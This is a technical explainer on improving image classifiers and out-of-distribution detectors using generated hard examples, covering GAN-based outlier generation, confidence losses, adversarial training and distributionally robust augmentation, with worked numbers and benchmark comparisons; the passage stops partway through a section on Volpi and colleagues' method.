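# Training on synthetic out-of-distribution examples made by maximising the loss of several models

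## What counts as out of distribution, and how the method works in outline

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. Engineers train it on labelled examples and usually measure its accuracy on more examples of the same kind, but in use it also receives other kinds of input. Researchers call an input in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. Classifiers often handle OOD inputs badly, and nobody can collect examples of every kind. One approach is to train a second network, the generator, to produce inputs on which existing models do badly. Engineers then use these inputs to train a classifier, or a detector that decides whether an input is in-distribution or OOD.

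The parts of this method have been studied, but combining them is not an established technique. In the combined method, one generator makes examples to maximise the loss of several models, and a new model is trained on those examples. The closest published method seems to be NAS-OoD (2021), which uses generated data to choose a network's architecture, not to train its weights.

Suppose a classifier has three classes, dog, cat and horse, and is trained only on photographs. A pencil drawing of a dog and a photograph of a truck are both out of distribution, but they call for different responses, and much of the method's difficulty comes from this difference.

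### Why a classifier can be confidently wrong

For each input $x$ the network computes one number per class, the logit $f_k(x)$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The largest of these probabilities is the classifier's confidence. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log p_y(x)$ for an example $x$ whose right class is $y$. The loss is about 0.1 when the right class has probability 0.9, and about 4.6 when it has probability 0.01. Training therefore penalises confident mistakes heavily, but only on examples in the training set, which contains no trucks. Since the three probabilities must add up to one, the classifier will always label the truck as one of the animals.

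A classifier may confidently assign an out-of-distribution input to one of the classes it knows, because training only rewards features that separate those classes from each other. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat-dog classifier shown an airplane. If the airplane happens to have a feature that tells cats from dogs, the classifier may confidently label it as one of them, although it looks like neither. Similarly, if a classifier separates horses from dogs and cats by their long flat flanks, it could confidently label a truck as a horse.

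The exponential in the softmax makes overconfidence worse. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 67%. Tripling all three raises the confidence to 95% without changing their ranking. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute many high-confidence errors to the exponential's fast growth. They found that a classifier of handwritten digits classified random noise with an average confidence of 91%.

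Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved an extreme version for ReLU networks, a common type built from piecewise linear units. When almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger constants, the network eventually behaves as a single linear function (plus a constant) along that line. The gaps between its logits then grow with the distance, and under a mild condition on the weights its confidence in one class tends to 100%. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have upper and lower limits, and the effect on real images is milder. The same paper reports a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, whose average confidence was 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images and 0.800 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

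### Two kinds of shift, two right answers

The drawing is a case of covariate shift, where the inputs look different but still belong to the known classes, so the right output is still "dog". $P(x)$ changes between training and use while $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. The truck is a case of semantic shift, where the inputs belong to none of the known classes and the model should flag them. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes, so an input can shift along both, as a drawing of a truck would.

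A single detector for "unusual input" serves these two aims badly, and there is evidence that existing detectors respond to the wrong kind of unusualness. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) assembles 31,807 images from 637 classes missing from ImageNet-1K, a standard photograph collection with a thousand classes, and chooses them to look as much like the original collection as possible. The paper compares these new objects with ImageNet-R, which contains familiar objects in unfamiliar styles. At equal visual distance from the training images, modern detectors reacted more strongly to the unfamiliar styles than to the new objects. In one demonstration, zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich left the classifier's prediction unchanged but lowered the image's rank under two detectors by 38.4% and 39.6%. These results suggest that a detector could well reject the dog drawing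 and accept the truck, when it should do the opposite.

The line between the shifts also depends on what the classifier has learned. Yang and colleagues describe a classifier with two classes, dog and vehicle, that receives a picture of a cat. Under the definition this is semantic shift, but the training data would fit the classes animal and vehicle just as well, and the cat would then be an unusual member of a known class. A donkey would raise the same question for the animal classifier. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) therefore measures both shifts in levels, as distances from the training data, with no single cut-off between in and out of distribution.

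### Scoring a detector

Most detectors give each input a score and compare it with a threshold. The simplest detector, Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, uses the classifier's own confidence as the score and flags inputs with low confidence. It works better than the 91% figure suggests, because confidence on OOD inputs, though often high, tends to be lower than on correctly classified inputs.

Papers on OOD detection often report two metrics, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random OOD input as more unusual than a random in-distribution one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set to let 95% of in-distribution inputs pass, so lower is better. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reports cutting FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%.

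AUROC and FPR95 can give quite different impressions of the same detector. When the CIFAR-10 classifier of Hein and colleagues was tested against house numbers, its AUROC was 0.850, which seems respectable, but its FPR95 was 0.783, meaning it accepted nearly four in five house numbers as in-distribution. Neither metric measures whether a classifier labels a drawing of a dog "dog". Measuring that requires ordinary accuracy on shifted inputs with known labels. Worse, a benchmark that counts drawings as out of distribution will reward a detector for rejecting them.

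### The generator and the loop

The machinery for generating inputs comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an image. A discriminator $D$ receives either a real image or a generated one and outputs the probability that it is real. The two train against each other, and the inventors compare them to counterfeiters and police:

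$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, with unlimited capacity, this game reaches its optimum when the generator reproduces the training distribution and the discriminator outputs one half everywhere. A perfect GAN trained on photographs of dogs, cats and horses therefore produces more photographs of dogs, cats and horses. Producing out-of-distribution examples requires another term in the objective that pushes the output away from the training distribution.

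A loss-maximising generator takes that push from the models it is meant to defeat. Let there be $M$ target models, and let $\ell_m(G(z))$ be the loss of model $m$ on a generated input. In general form the generator solves

$$\max_G \; \mathbb{E}_z\big[A(\ell_1(G(z)), \dots, \ell_M(G(z))) - \lambda R(G(z))\big]$$

where $A$ combines the losses into one number, $R$ is a penalty on unsuitable output, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

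One round of training goes as follows. The generator turns a batch of noise into images, and every target model computes its loss on them. The gradient of the combined loss runs back through the target models, whose weights stay fixed for this step, and into the generator, whose weights change so that the loss rises. Then the generator stays fixed. It produces a new batch, the training program attaches a label to each image and mixes the batch with real data, and the classifier or detector takes a step on the mixture. The two steps alternate. (Adversarial training has a similar rhythm but alters existing inputs within a set limit.)

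Alternating between training the generator and training the classifier helps only if the classifier is one of the target models, or becomes one later. Otherwise the generator's objective never changes, and engineers could train it once and reuse its images. When the classifier is a target, training it on the generated images changes the generator's objective, so the generator starts producing images that expose other weaknesses. *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples* (Sricharan and Srivastava, 2018) uses this kind of loop with a single target. The generator is trained to produce images away from the training data on which the classifier is confident, and the classifier is trained to be uncertain about them.

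Such a loop is not guaranteed to converge. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classes the alternating gradient steps used for GANs as practical methods, not exact solvers. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that a generator trained too long against an unchanged discriminator can collapse, mapping many noise values to the same image. A loss-maximising generator seems at least as prone to this, since it can score highly by producing a single image that gives all the target models a high loss.

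### Four open choices

The general formula leaves much unspecified, including the loss. If the generator aims at a known class, the natural loss is cross-entropy against that class. For the animal classifier, this loss is high for pictures of dogs that the models call cats or horses. If the output is supposed to belong to no class, there is no right label to compute cross-entropy against. The loss can then measure how far the prediction lies from an even spread over the classes, so it is highest when the models confidently call, for example, a truck a horse.

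High loss alone does not make an input OOD. A blurred but ordinary photograph of a dog can have a high loss, and so can meaningless static. For labelled examples, the penalty therefore has to keep the class intact, because a generator can otherwise raise the loss by turning the dog into a cat and keeping the label "dog". For outliers, it has to keep the output away from genuine animals and, preferably, from static. Hein and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 classifier to be unsure about noise images that an optimiser had altered to raise its confidence. Average confidence on such noise fell from 1.000 to 0.112, and FPR95 against house numbers fell from 0.783 to 0.118. FPR95 barely changed against CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those of CIFAR-10 but show other classes, going from 0.715 to 0.711.

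Artificial outliers may work better when they are closer to the training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, trained a small network on two clusters of points in a plane and 100 artificial outliers. The network stayed overconfident in the space around the clusters when the outliers were scattered over a square 100 units wide, but was confident only on the clusters when the square was 40 units wide. This is a toy problem in two dimensions, and images have thousands, but the result shows why a designer might penalise distance from the training data.

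The method also needs a way to combine the target models' losses. Suppose three models have losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 6 on one image and 2, 2 and 2 on another. The mean and the maximum both favour the first image, which only one model gets badly wrong, while the minimum favours the second, which all three find difficult. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a measure of disagreement among networks of different architectures, which is high when each network is sure of a different class. Their generator can raise disagreement while keeping the image visually close to the training data, which produces new objects in a familiar style. It can also lower disagreement while making the image look less like the training data, which produces familiar objects in a new style. They used the images to test detectors and did not train any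 models on them, but the design shows that the loss and the penalty together largely determine which kind of shift the generator produces.

The remaining choice is how to label each generated image. It can keep the class the generator aimed at, take a uniform target (one third each for dog, cat and horse), or go into a reject class, an extra output that stands for "none of the known classes". *RODEO* (2025), a method for outlier detection, puts its generated outliers in such a class. Li and colleagues found that a reject class helps only when the training outliers resemble those that appear later. They trained a network to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the reject class. It rejected bottles and cans but failed to reject hamsters and mice.

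If the generator produces something close to a drawing of a dog and the training program wrongly assigns it the uniform target, the classifier learns to make low-confidence predictions on drawings of dogs. This reduces accuracy under covariate shift, which the method might otherwise have improved. Li and colleagues measured a similar effect for outlier exposure, which trains a model to give low-confidence predictions on an auxiliary set of outliers. Accuracy under covariate shift dropped by more than 10%. A person who picks outliers by hand can check them and remove any dogs, but a generator trained to raise the loss produces whatever the penalty allows, and the training program labels it automatically.

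## Generating outliers to train a detector

Training a detector on generated outliers goes back at least to the papers by Lee and colleagues and by Sricharan and Srivastava. Both pair a classifier with a GAN and train the classifier to predict a uniform distribution over the classes for every generated image. Lee and colleagues train their generator to produce images close to the training data on which the classifier is already unsure. Sricharan and Srivastava train theirs to produce images on which the classifier is confidently wrong, so only their generator maximises the loss. Newer detectors outperform the GAN of Lee and colleagues by a wide margin, but the choice between these two aims still arises in methods from 2025.

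### The confidence loss

Lee and colleagues begin with a loss for training a classifier when outliers are available from somewhere:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{out}}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p(x))\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights, $P_{\text{in}}$ for the distribution of the training data and $P_{\text{out}}$ for the source of outliers. The term on the left is the ordinary cross-entropy on dogs, cats and horses. The term on the right applies only to outliers. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, to compare the uniform distribution $U$ with the classifier's prediction $p$. With $K$ classes it works out as

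$$\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p) = -\log K - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k$$

The divergence is zero when all classes have the same probability, and it grows without limit as the probability of any class approaches zero. If the animal classifier gives a truck the probabilities (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the divergence is about 1.98, compared with about 0.01 for (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The classifier can therefore lower its loss by spreading its probabilities evenly whenever it receives an outlier, and $\beta$ weights this goal relative to accuracy on real animals. Lee and colleagues call the whole expression the confidence loss. The classifier keeps its three outputs, so Hendrycks and Gimpel's softmax baseline can still serve as the detector.

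The choice of outliers mattered a great deal. Lee and colleagues trained a VGGNet, a standard convolutional network, to read the house numbers of SVHN, with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers. They tested it on two datasets not used in training, TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) and LSUN (pictures of scenes). AUROC rose from 64.6% to 100% on TinyImageNet and from 61.8% to 100% on LSUN.

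Lee and colleagues then swapped the roles, training on CIFAR-10 with SVHN as the outliers. AUROC against SVHN itself rose from 46.6% to 99.9%, but it fell from 39.6% to 31.8% against TinyImageNet and from 40.7% to 34.8% against LSUN. These figures are strange because the network scored below 50%, the level of guessing, even before it was trained on outliers. Still, the fall does not seem to be specific to that network. With AlexNet, an older architecture, AUROC started above 50% and also fell, from 59.2% to 52.1% on TinyImageNet and from 56.3% to 51.5% on LSUN. A network can learn to recognise SVHN's house numbers without learning anything about where its own classes end, and Lee and colleagues suspect that house numbers do not cover the kinds of image in the other sets.

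### A generator that helps the classifier

Since outliers near the training data had worked better on points in a plane, Lee and colleagues changed the GAN objective to produce such outliers:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p(G(z)))\big] + \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The two terms with $D$ are the ordinary GAN objective, which pulls the generator's output towards the training data. The KL term pulls it towards images on which the classifier's prediction is nearly uniform. A trained classifier usually makes confident predictions on typical dogs and cats, so this term moves the output away from the densest part of the data. If the two effects balance, the generator should produce images at the edge of the data, which look almost like animals but get nearly uniform predictions from the classifier.

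The three networks train together. In each round, the discriminator first takes a step to better distinguish real images from generated ones. The generator then takes a step to lower $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ plus $\beta$ times the divergence. Finally, the classifier takes a step on the confidence loss, using the generated images in place of real outliers. Lee and colleagues' argument that this procedure must converge does not hold, because it relies on the procedure steadily lowering the objective, and the discriminator's step raises it.

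The generator and the classifier are both trained to lower the divergence, so they cooperate on this term. The generator therefore produces images on which the classifier's predictions are already close to uniform. An image with the prediction (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), for example, leaves almost nothing to correct. Lee and colleagues rely on the assumption that a classifier that is unsure all along the edge of the data should also be unsure further out. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) disputes this, and also reports that the generator left parts of the edge uncovered.

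Vernekar and colleagues also objected to the experiment meant to show that the generator finds the edge. Lee and colleagues trained the generator on two clusters of points in a plane, and the generated points surrounded the clusters. But the classifier that guided the generator had already trained on outliers from a small box around those clusters, so it already contained the information that the generator was supposed to discover.

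The results on images were still better than with real house numbers as outliers. For the VGGNet trained on CIFAR-10, joint training brought AUROC to 72.0% on TinyImageNet and 75.1% on LSUN. FPR95 on LSUN fell from 86.0% to 60.9%, so the detector still accepted three in five scenes. For the network trained on house numbers, FPR95 on LSUN fell from 53.7% to 1.1%. Accuracy on the known classes hardly moved in either case. (These figures come after tuning on images from the outlier sets used in the tests.)

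An unmodified GAN, trained only to imitate the data, often helped too, although the modified one did better in every comparison. Lee and colleagues suggest that the unmodified GAN imitates the data imperfectly enough to produce a few images near the edge of the data distribution. Some of the benefit may therefore come from these errors rather than from the KL term.

Lee and colleagues also tried penalising generated images that resemble each other. For the CIFAR-10 network, this raised AUROC from 72.0% to 78.4% on TinyImageNet and from 75.1% to 80.7% on LSUN, but it worsened FPR95 on house numbers from 74.6% to 86.8%. They made the penalty optional because it complicates training and the gains were inconsistent.

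### Reversing the sign

Sricharan and Srivastava keep the same ingredients but have the generator maximise the objective that Lee and colleagues' generator minimises. Vernekar and colleagues describe the result as a similar approach "with slight modifications". On paper the change is indeed small, but it alters both parts of the generator's task, which becomes

$$\max_G \; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(G(z)) \,\|\, U)\big] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

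The KL term now rewards the generator for images on which the classifier is confident. The classifier is still trained to lower the divergence on the same images, so the two networks have opposing objectives. This is a case of the general formula for a loss-maximising generator, with one target model whose loss is the distance of its prediction from uniform.

The sign also changes for the discriminator term. An ordinary GAN generator lowers $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ by producing images that the discriminator classifies as real. Here the generator raises this quantity instead, by producing images that the discriminator can easily distinguish from real ones. The discriminator is also trained to raise it, so the two networks no longer compete. The quantity reaches its maximum of zero, and stops influencing the generator, once the discriminator assigns an image zero probability of being real. The term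 prevents the generated images from coinciding with the training data, but nothing in the objective keeps them close to that data.

The example below shows the difference with the three-class animal classifier. The discriminator's outputs are invented, $\beta$ is 1, and the probabilities are in the order dog, cat, horse.

| Image | Classifier's prediction | Discriminator's output | Lee and colleagues' generator (lower is better) | Sricharan and Srivastava's generator (higher is better) |
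|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph of a dog | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.5 | 1.29 | 0.29 |
| Animal that could be any of the three | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.5 | −0.68 | −0.68 |
| Truck that the classifier calls a horse | (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) | 0.01 | 1.97 | 0.98 |
| Static that the classifier calls a dog | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.0001 | 1.98 | 0.99 |

The ambiguous animal scores by far the highest under Lee and colleagues' objective and the lowest under Sricharan and Srivastava's, which scores the truck much higher. This seems a clear advantage for the loss-maximising version, because the classifier needs to unlearn its mistake about the truck, but static scores slightly higher still. The objective therefore does not push the generator to produce trucks rather than static, and a classifier that has learned to be unsure about static may remain confident about trucks.

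Sricharan and Srivastava also swap the two distributions inside the KL term when they train the generator, but not when they train the classifier. They say the original order gives the classifier stronger gradients. There also seems to be a good reason to use the swapped order for the generator. Take the prediction (0.4999, 0.4999, 0.0002), which gives horse almost no probability and splits the rest evenly between dog and cat. In the original order its divergence is about 2.20, higher than the 1.98 for a confident prediction of dog. A generator that maximised this could do well by producing images that merely rule out one class. The swapped order scores the confident prediction higher, at 0.99 compared with 0.40 for the split one.

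Sricharan and Srivastava first tested the method on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in 47 classes, with pictures of clothing as the outliers. Their generator produced what look like well-defined but incomplete characters, while the generator of Lee and colleagues produced whole ones. The objective would also have allowed static, but perhaps the generator's architecture or the course of training kept its output near the data. The detector's performance came close to that of a classifier trained on the clothing pictures themselves.

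In their other experiment, they trained a VGGNet on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, ImageNet and LSUN. They claim an average AUROC gain of about 12% over Lee and colleagues' method across the three sets. This is the most direct evidence that a loss-maximising generator can beat a cooperative one, but it is thin. In a short workshop paper, they present the results as charts, report no repeated runs, and do not say whether the 12% means percentage points. They also reversed the KL term and the discriminator term together, so the paper does not show which change produced the gain.

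A generator's training objective can explicitly keep its outputs close to the data. In *Cascade Watchdog* (Amigo, Bui and colleagues, 2021), the generator starts from a real training image and returns a version altered by a set distance. The method also uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images and does badly on unfamiliar ones. The generator's loss penalises departures from the set distance between the altered image and its original, and likewise between the altered image and its reconstruction. The penalty is twice as large for exceeding the distance as for falling short. Because every output has its own original, the generator is less able to keep producing the same image, although training still collapsed when the distance was too large.

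In a small test with handwritten digits as the known data, the autoencoder alone detected 9,347 of 10,000 clothing pictures. A second network, trained to separate digits from the generated images, detected an average of 40% of the remaining 653 while rejecting no digits. Amigo and colleagues' method has the constraint that Sricharan and Srivastava's lacks, but it does not search for confident mistakes, because it does not use a classifier's loss to guide the generator.

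### Easy outliers first, then hard ones

In *Out-of-distribution Detection with Boundary Aware Learning*, Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2022) moved the search for outliers from images to features, the lists of numbers that a network computes just before its logits. They froze a trained classifier and trained a GAN on its features. The discriminator, which also serves as the detector, takes a feature and a class label and learns to accept only real features with the right label.

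The outliers for this training range from easy to hard. To make easy ones, the program takes a batch of real features, finds the smallest and largest value of each number in the list, and picks points at random within those limits. Real features occupy narrow regions, so most of these points fall in empty space. To make a hard one, the generator first imitates a real feature $f$ of class $c$, and the program then moves the imitation a small step:

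$$\tilde f = f - \epsilon\, \mathrm{sgn}\!\left(\frac{\partial D(f; c)}{\partial f}\right)$$

The step size $\epsilon$ varies at random. The imitations improve during training, so the steps start closer to real features and the outliers become harder to separate from those features.

Boundary aware learning generates its outliers without using the classifier's loss. The generator only imitates, and the step moves a feature in the direction that lowers the discriminator's output. The outliers are hard because of where they start, not because they expose an error. In that respect the method is closer to the cooperative design of Lee and colleagues, whose joint training Pei and colleagues cite as their inspiration.

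At test time the detector multiplies the classifier's confidence by the discriminator's output. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with TinyImageNet as the outliers, this cut FPR95 from 41.1% for the softmax baseline to 5.0%. A plain GAN on the same features, without the extra outliers, reached 17.9%. Adding the easy and hard outliers lowered this to 8.1%, and training on wrongly labelled features as well lowered it to 5.0%. Pei and colleagues added the easy and hard outliers together, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the hard ones or of the progression from easy to hard. Against Generalized ODIN, the strongest earlier detector in most of their tests, the largest improvement in FPR95 was 13.9 points, from 31.2% to 17.3%, for a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on house numbers.

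### How the early generators compare with current detectors

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception*, Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues (2020) applied Lee and colleagues' joint training to pictures of road users. Training was unstable at first, and they had to redesign both the generator and the discriminator. They used ImageNet pictures as outliers and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a detector accepts in-distribution images but few outliers. On ten classes from the nuScenes driving dataset, joint training raised this area from 64.5% to 75.0% when the detector used the classifier's confidence.

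They got a larger gain without any generator by comparing the classifier's logits for each image with the average logits for the predicted class, instead of using the classifier's confidence. An ordinary classifier with this score reached 88.8%, and joint training added less than three points. In one example, the jointly trained classifier was highly confident that a horse-drawn carriage was a car, but the comparison of logits flagged it.

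The early GAN does worse than no outlier training on datasets with more classes. *BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares it with newer methods on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, which have a hundred classes each. The table below gives the average over several outlier sets. ReAct adjusts the internal signals of a trained classifier and needs no outliers. VOS samples outliers in feature space, assuming that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud. DreamOOD picks unlikely points in a feature space and turns them into pictures with a diffusion model, which builds an image by removing noise step by step.

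| Method | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC | ImageNet-100 FPR95 | ImageNet-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 80.15% | 76.45% | 48.08% | 90.01% |
| ReAct | 77.46% | 78.86% | 41.17% | 91.64% |
| GAN of Lee and colleagues | 87.36% | 69.21% | 85.42% | 66.98% |
| VOS | 73.98% | 79.48% | 49.02% | 90.03% |
| DreamOOD | 40.31% | 90.15% | 38.76% | 92.02% |
| BOOD | 10.67% | 97.42% | 35.37% | 92.44% |

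The GAN also lowered accuracy, from 79.0% to 70.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 87.6% to 79.5% on ImageNet-100. Lee and colleagues saw no such loss with ten classes, and neither did Nitsch and colleagues on nuScenes, so the method may simply scale badly. These rows call for some caution because *GOOD* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same softmax figures for ImageNet-100 to the second decimal, which suggests that papers copy such numbers from one another without rerunning the experiments. The tables also leave out Sricharan and Srivastava's method, so they don't show how a loss-maximising GAN would do on a hundred classes.

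BOOD, by Liao and colleagues, also raises the loss, but without training a generator to do so. It represents each training image as a point in a feature space that a diffusion model can turn back into images. It moves each point in small steps that raise the classifier's loss, and counts the steps until the classifier changes its answer. It then selects the points that needed the fewest steps, pushes them slightly past the boundary, and has the diffusion model generate images from them. Starting from real images and limiting the number of steps keeps the outliers near the data, which Sricharan and Srivastava's objective does not do. However, a dog image pushed across the boundary may become an ordinary cat image rather than an outlier. Accuracy stayed within about a point of the baseline on both datasets, so such cases were apparently rare or did little harm.

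Gao and colleagues steer a diffusion model in the cooperative direction. Their method, GOOD, starts from a prompt that names a known class and moves the image towards lower values of $\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$, which is small when all the classifier's logits are low. A variant moves the image away from the features of the training images. They found that outliers too close to the data are indistinguishable from it, while outliers too far away are so easy to separate that the classifier learns only a loose boundary. Because the step sizes affect this distance, they mix images from 25 combinations of step sizes. They report better detection than earlier methods that use generated outliers.

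One recent method generates outliers by increasing the loss, and another is guided by the classifier's uncertainty. Both have reported gains, so it is hard to attribute the gains to either objective alone. Both methods also start near real classes and use a diffusion model trained on a very wide range of images, and these shared features may matter more than the sign of the objective.

In practice, many engineers would use no outliers. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) favours post-hoc detectors, which compute a score from a trained classifier, and notes that they leave accuracy unchanged and need no retraining. The ImageNet-100 figures somewhat support this preference, since ReAct comes within six points of BOOD on FPR95 and within one point on AUROC. Ordinary training is also a good starting point. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution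 Detection in Image Classification*, compared four losses on the same network, none of which uses outliers, and plain cross-entropy gave the most consistent AUROC.

*RankOOD* (2025) describes methods that train with outliers as often the strongest, but warns that they can overfit to the outliers used in training, as the CIFAR-10 network did with house numbers. According to *BootOOD* (2025), post-hoc detectors often stop improving when the outliers resemble the known classes. Recent work on generated outliers concentrates on these close cases. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) places artificial features in directions along which the real features of a class vary little, and uses held-out data to decide how far out to place them. It reports better detection of close outliers than methods that sample from Gaussian distributions or use diffusion models, and it needs neither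 generated images nor a GAN.

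## Generating hard labelled examples to train a classifier

A training program can prepare a classifier for covariate shift by taking a labelled photograph of a dog, changing the image until the classifier does badly on it, and keeping the label. The classifier then trains on the changed image with ordinary cross-entropy. This helps only if the image still shows a dog, and maximising the loss tends to produce images that no longer show one.

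### Adversarial training

The simplest version of this idea is adversarial training. Peng, Qiao and Zhao (2021), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization from a Single Source*, trace it to the discovery that very small changes to an image can make a deep network misclassify it. In its usual form, the training problem is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(\theta; x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

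The inner step searches for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss $\ell$ the most without altering any pixel value by more than $\epsilon$. The outer step adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the altered image. A fast method performs the inner step in a single update, moving every pixel value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) makes several smaller updates and moves any pixel value that passes the limit back within it.

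Small changes are enough because their effects add up. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. Suppose the gap between two logits changes by 0.02 for each unit of change in any one of these numbers. Moving every number by 0.03 in the worst direction then shifts the gap by about 1.8. Random changes of the same size typically shift it by only about 0.03, because they mostly cancel.

The limit on $\delta$ keeps the label correct, since a person can barely see the difference between the two images. It also restricts what the classifier can learn, because no set of such small changes turns a photograph into a drawing. A loss-maximising generator has no built-in limit, so it can make much larger changes but needs another way to keep the label correct. Adversarial training computes a new $\delta$ for each image and then discards it, while a generator stores what it has learned in its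 weights and applies it to new inputs. Adversarial training usually attacks the network being trained, although some versions attack several networks.

### The worst case over nearby distributions

Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, extend the inner step from single images to whole distributions. They train a classifier on one source of data, such as handwritten digits, and want it to work on digits from sources that nobody has specified in advance. Later papers call this task single domain generalisation. The starting problem is

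$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{P:\, D(P, P_0) \le \rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

where $P_0$ is the training distribution. Among all distributions within a distance $\rho$ of $P_0$, the inner problem looks for the one with the highest average loss.

The distance $D$ is a Wasserstein distance, the lowest average cost of turning one distribution into another by moving examples around. Volpi and colleagues measure the cost of moving an example in the features $h(x)$ of the network's last hidden layer:

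$$c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|h(x) - h(x')\|^2 \ \text{ if } y = y', \qquad \infty \ \text{ otherwise}$$

The method limits feature distance because pixel distance is a poor measure of meaning. Colouring a grey digit changes many pixel values but leaves it the same digit, so good features should hardly change. In the paper's tests, limiting feature distance gave better accuracy on unseen digit datasets than limiting pixel distance.

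Nobody can search through all distributions within the limit, so Volpi and colleagues replace the limit with a penalty of weight $\gamma$. A duality result then turns the search over distributions into a separate search for each example:

$$\sup_P \big\{\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta; x, y)] - \gamma D(P, P_0)\big\} = \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[\phi_\gamma(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta; x_0, y_0) = \sup_x \big\{\ell(\theta; x, y_0) - \gamma\, c\big((x,y_0),(x_0,y_0)\big)\big\}$$

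Each example can be maximised separately because it is penalised only for its own movement. Under a fixed limit, moving one example a long way would leave less room for the others. With the penalty, the worst distribution is therefore every example moved to its own worst place. Volpi and colleagues call $\phi_\gamma$ the robust surrogate loss, and the same identity bounds the loss over nearby distributions. To lower the surrogate, the program finds the maximising image $x^\star$ and takes an ordinary training step on it with the original label.

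Training alternates between updating the classifier and generating new examples. For digits, the program first trains the classifier for 100 steps. It then draws examples from the dataset and applies 15 steps of gradient ascent to each, raising the loss minus the penalty. It adds the altered images to the dataset with their original labels and repeats the cycle up to four times, then finishes by training on the enlarged dataset. A later round can start from an already altered image and measures distance from that image, so changes can build up beyond what one round allows.

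Volpi and colleagues use gradient ascent to alter the pixels of each image directly instead of training a generator, so nothing learned from altering one digit carries over to the next. In the general formula for a loss-maximising generator, their penalty corresponds to $R$, and a new search for each image replaces $G$.

### How far an example moves

A case with a single feature shows what $\gamma$ does. Suppose the loss rises with slope $g$ as the feature increases. Moving the example a distance $d$ adds $gd$ to the loss and costs $\frac{\gamma}{2}d^2$. The difference is largest at

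$$d = \frac{g}{\gamma}, \qquad \text{where it equals} \quad \frac{g^2}{2\gamma}$$

With $g = 2$ and $\gamma = 10$, the example moves 0.2 and the objective rises by 0.2. With $\gamma = 1$, it moves 2 and the objective rises by 2. A small $\gamma$ therefore allows distant examples and a large one keeps them near their originals. (In the main text, Volpi and colleagues give the rise as $g^2/\gamma$, but the calculation in their appendix agrees with the value here.)

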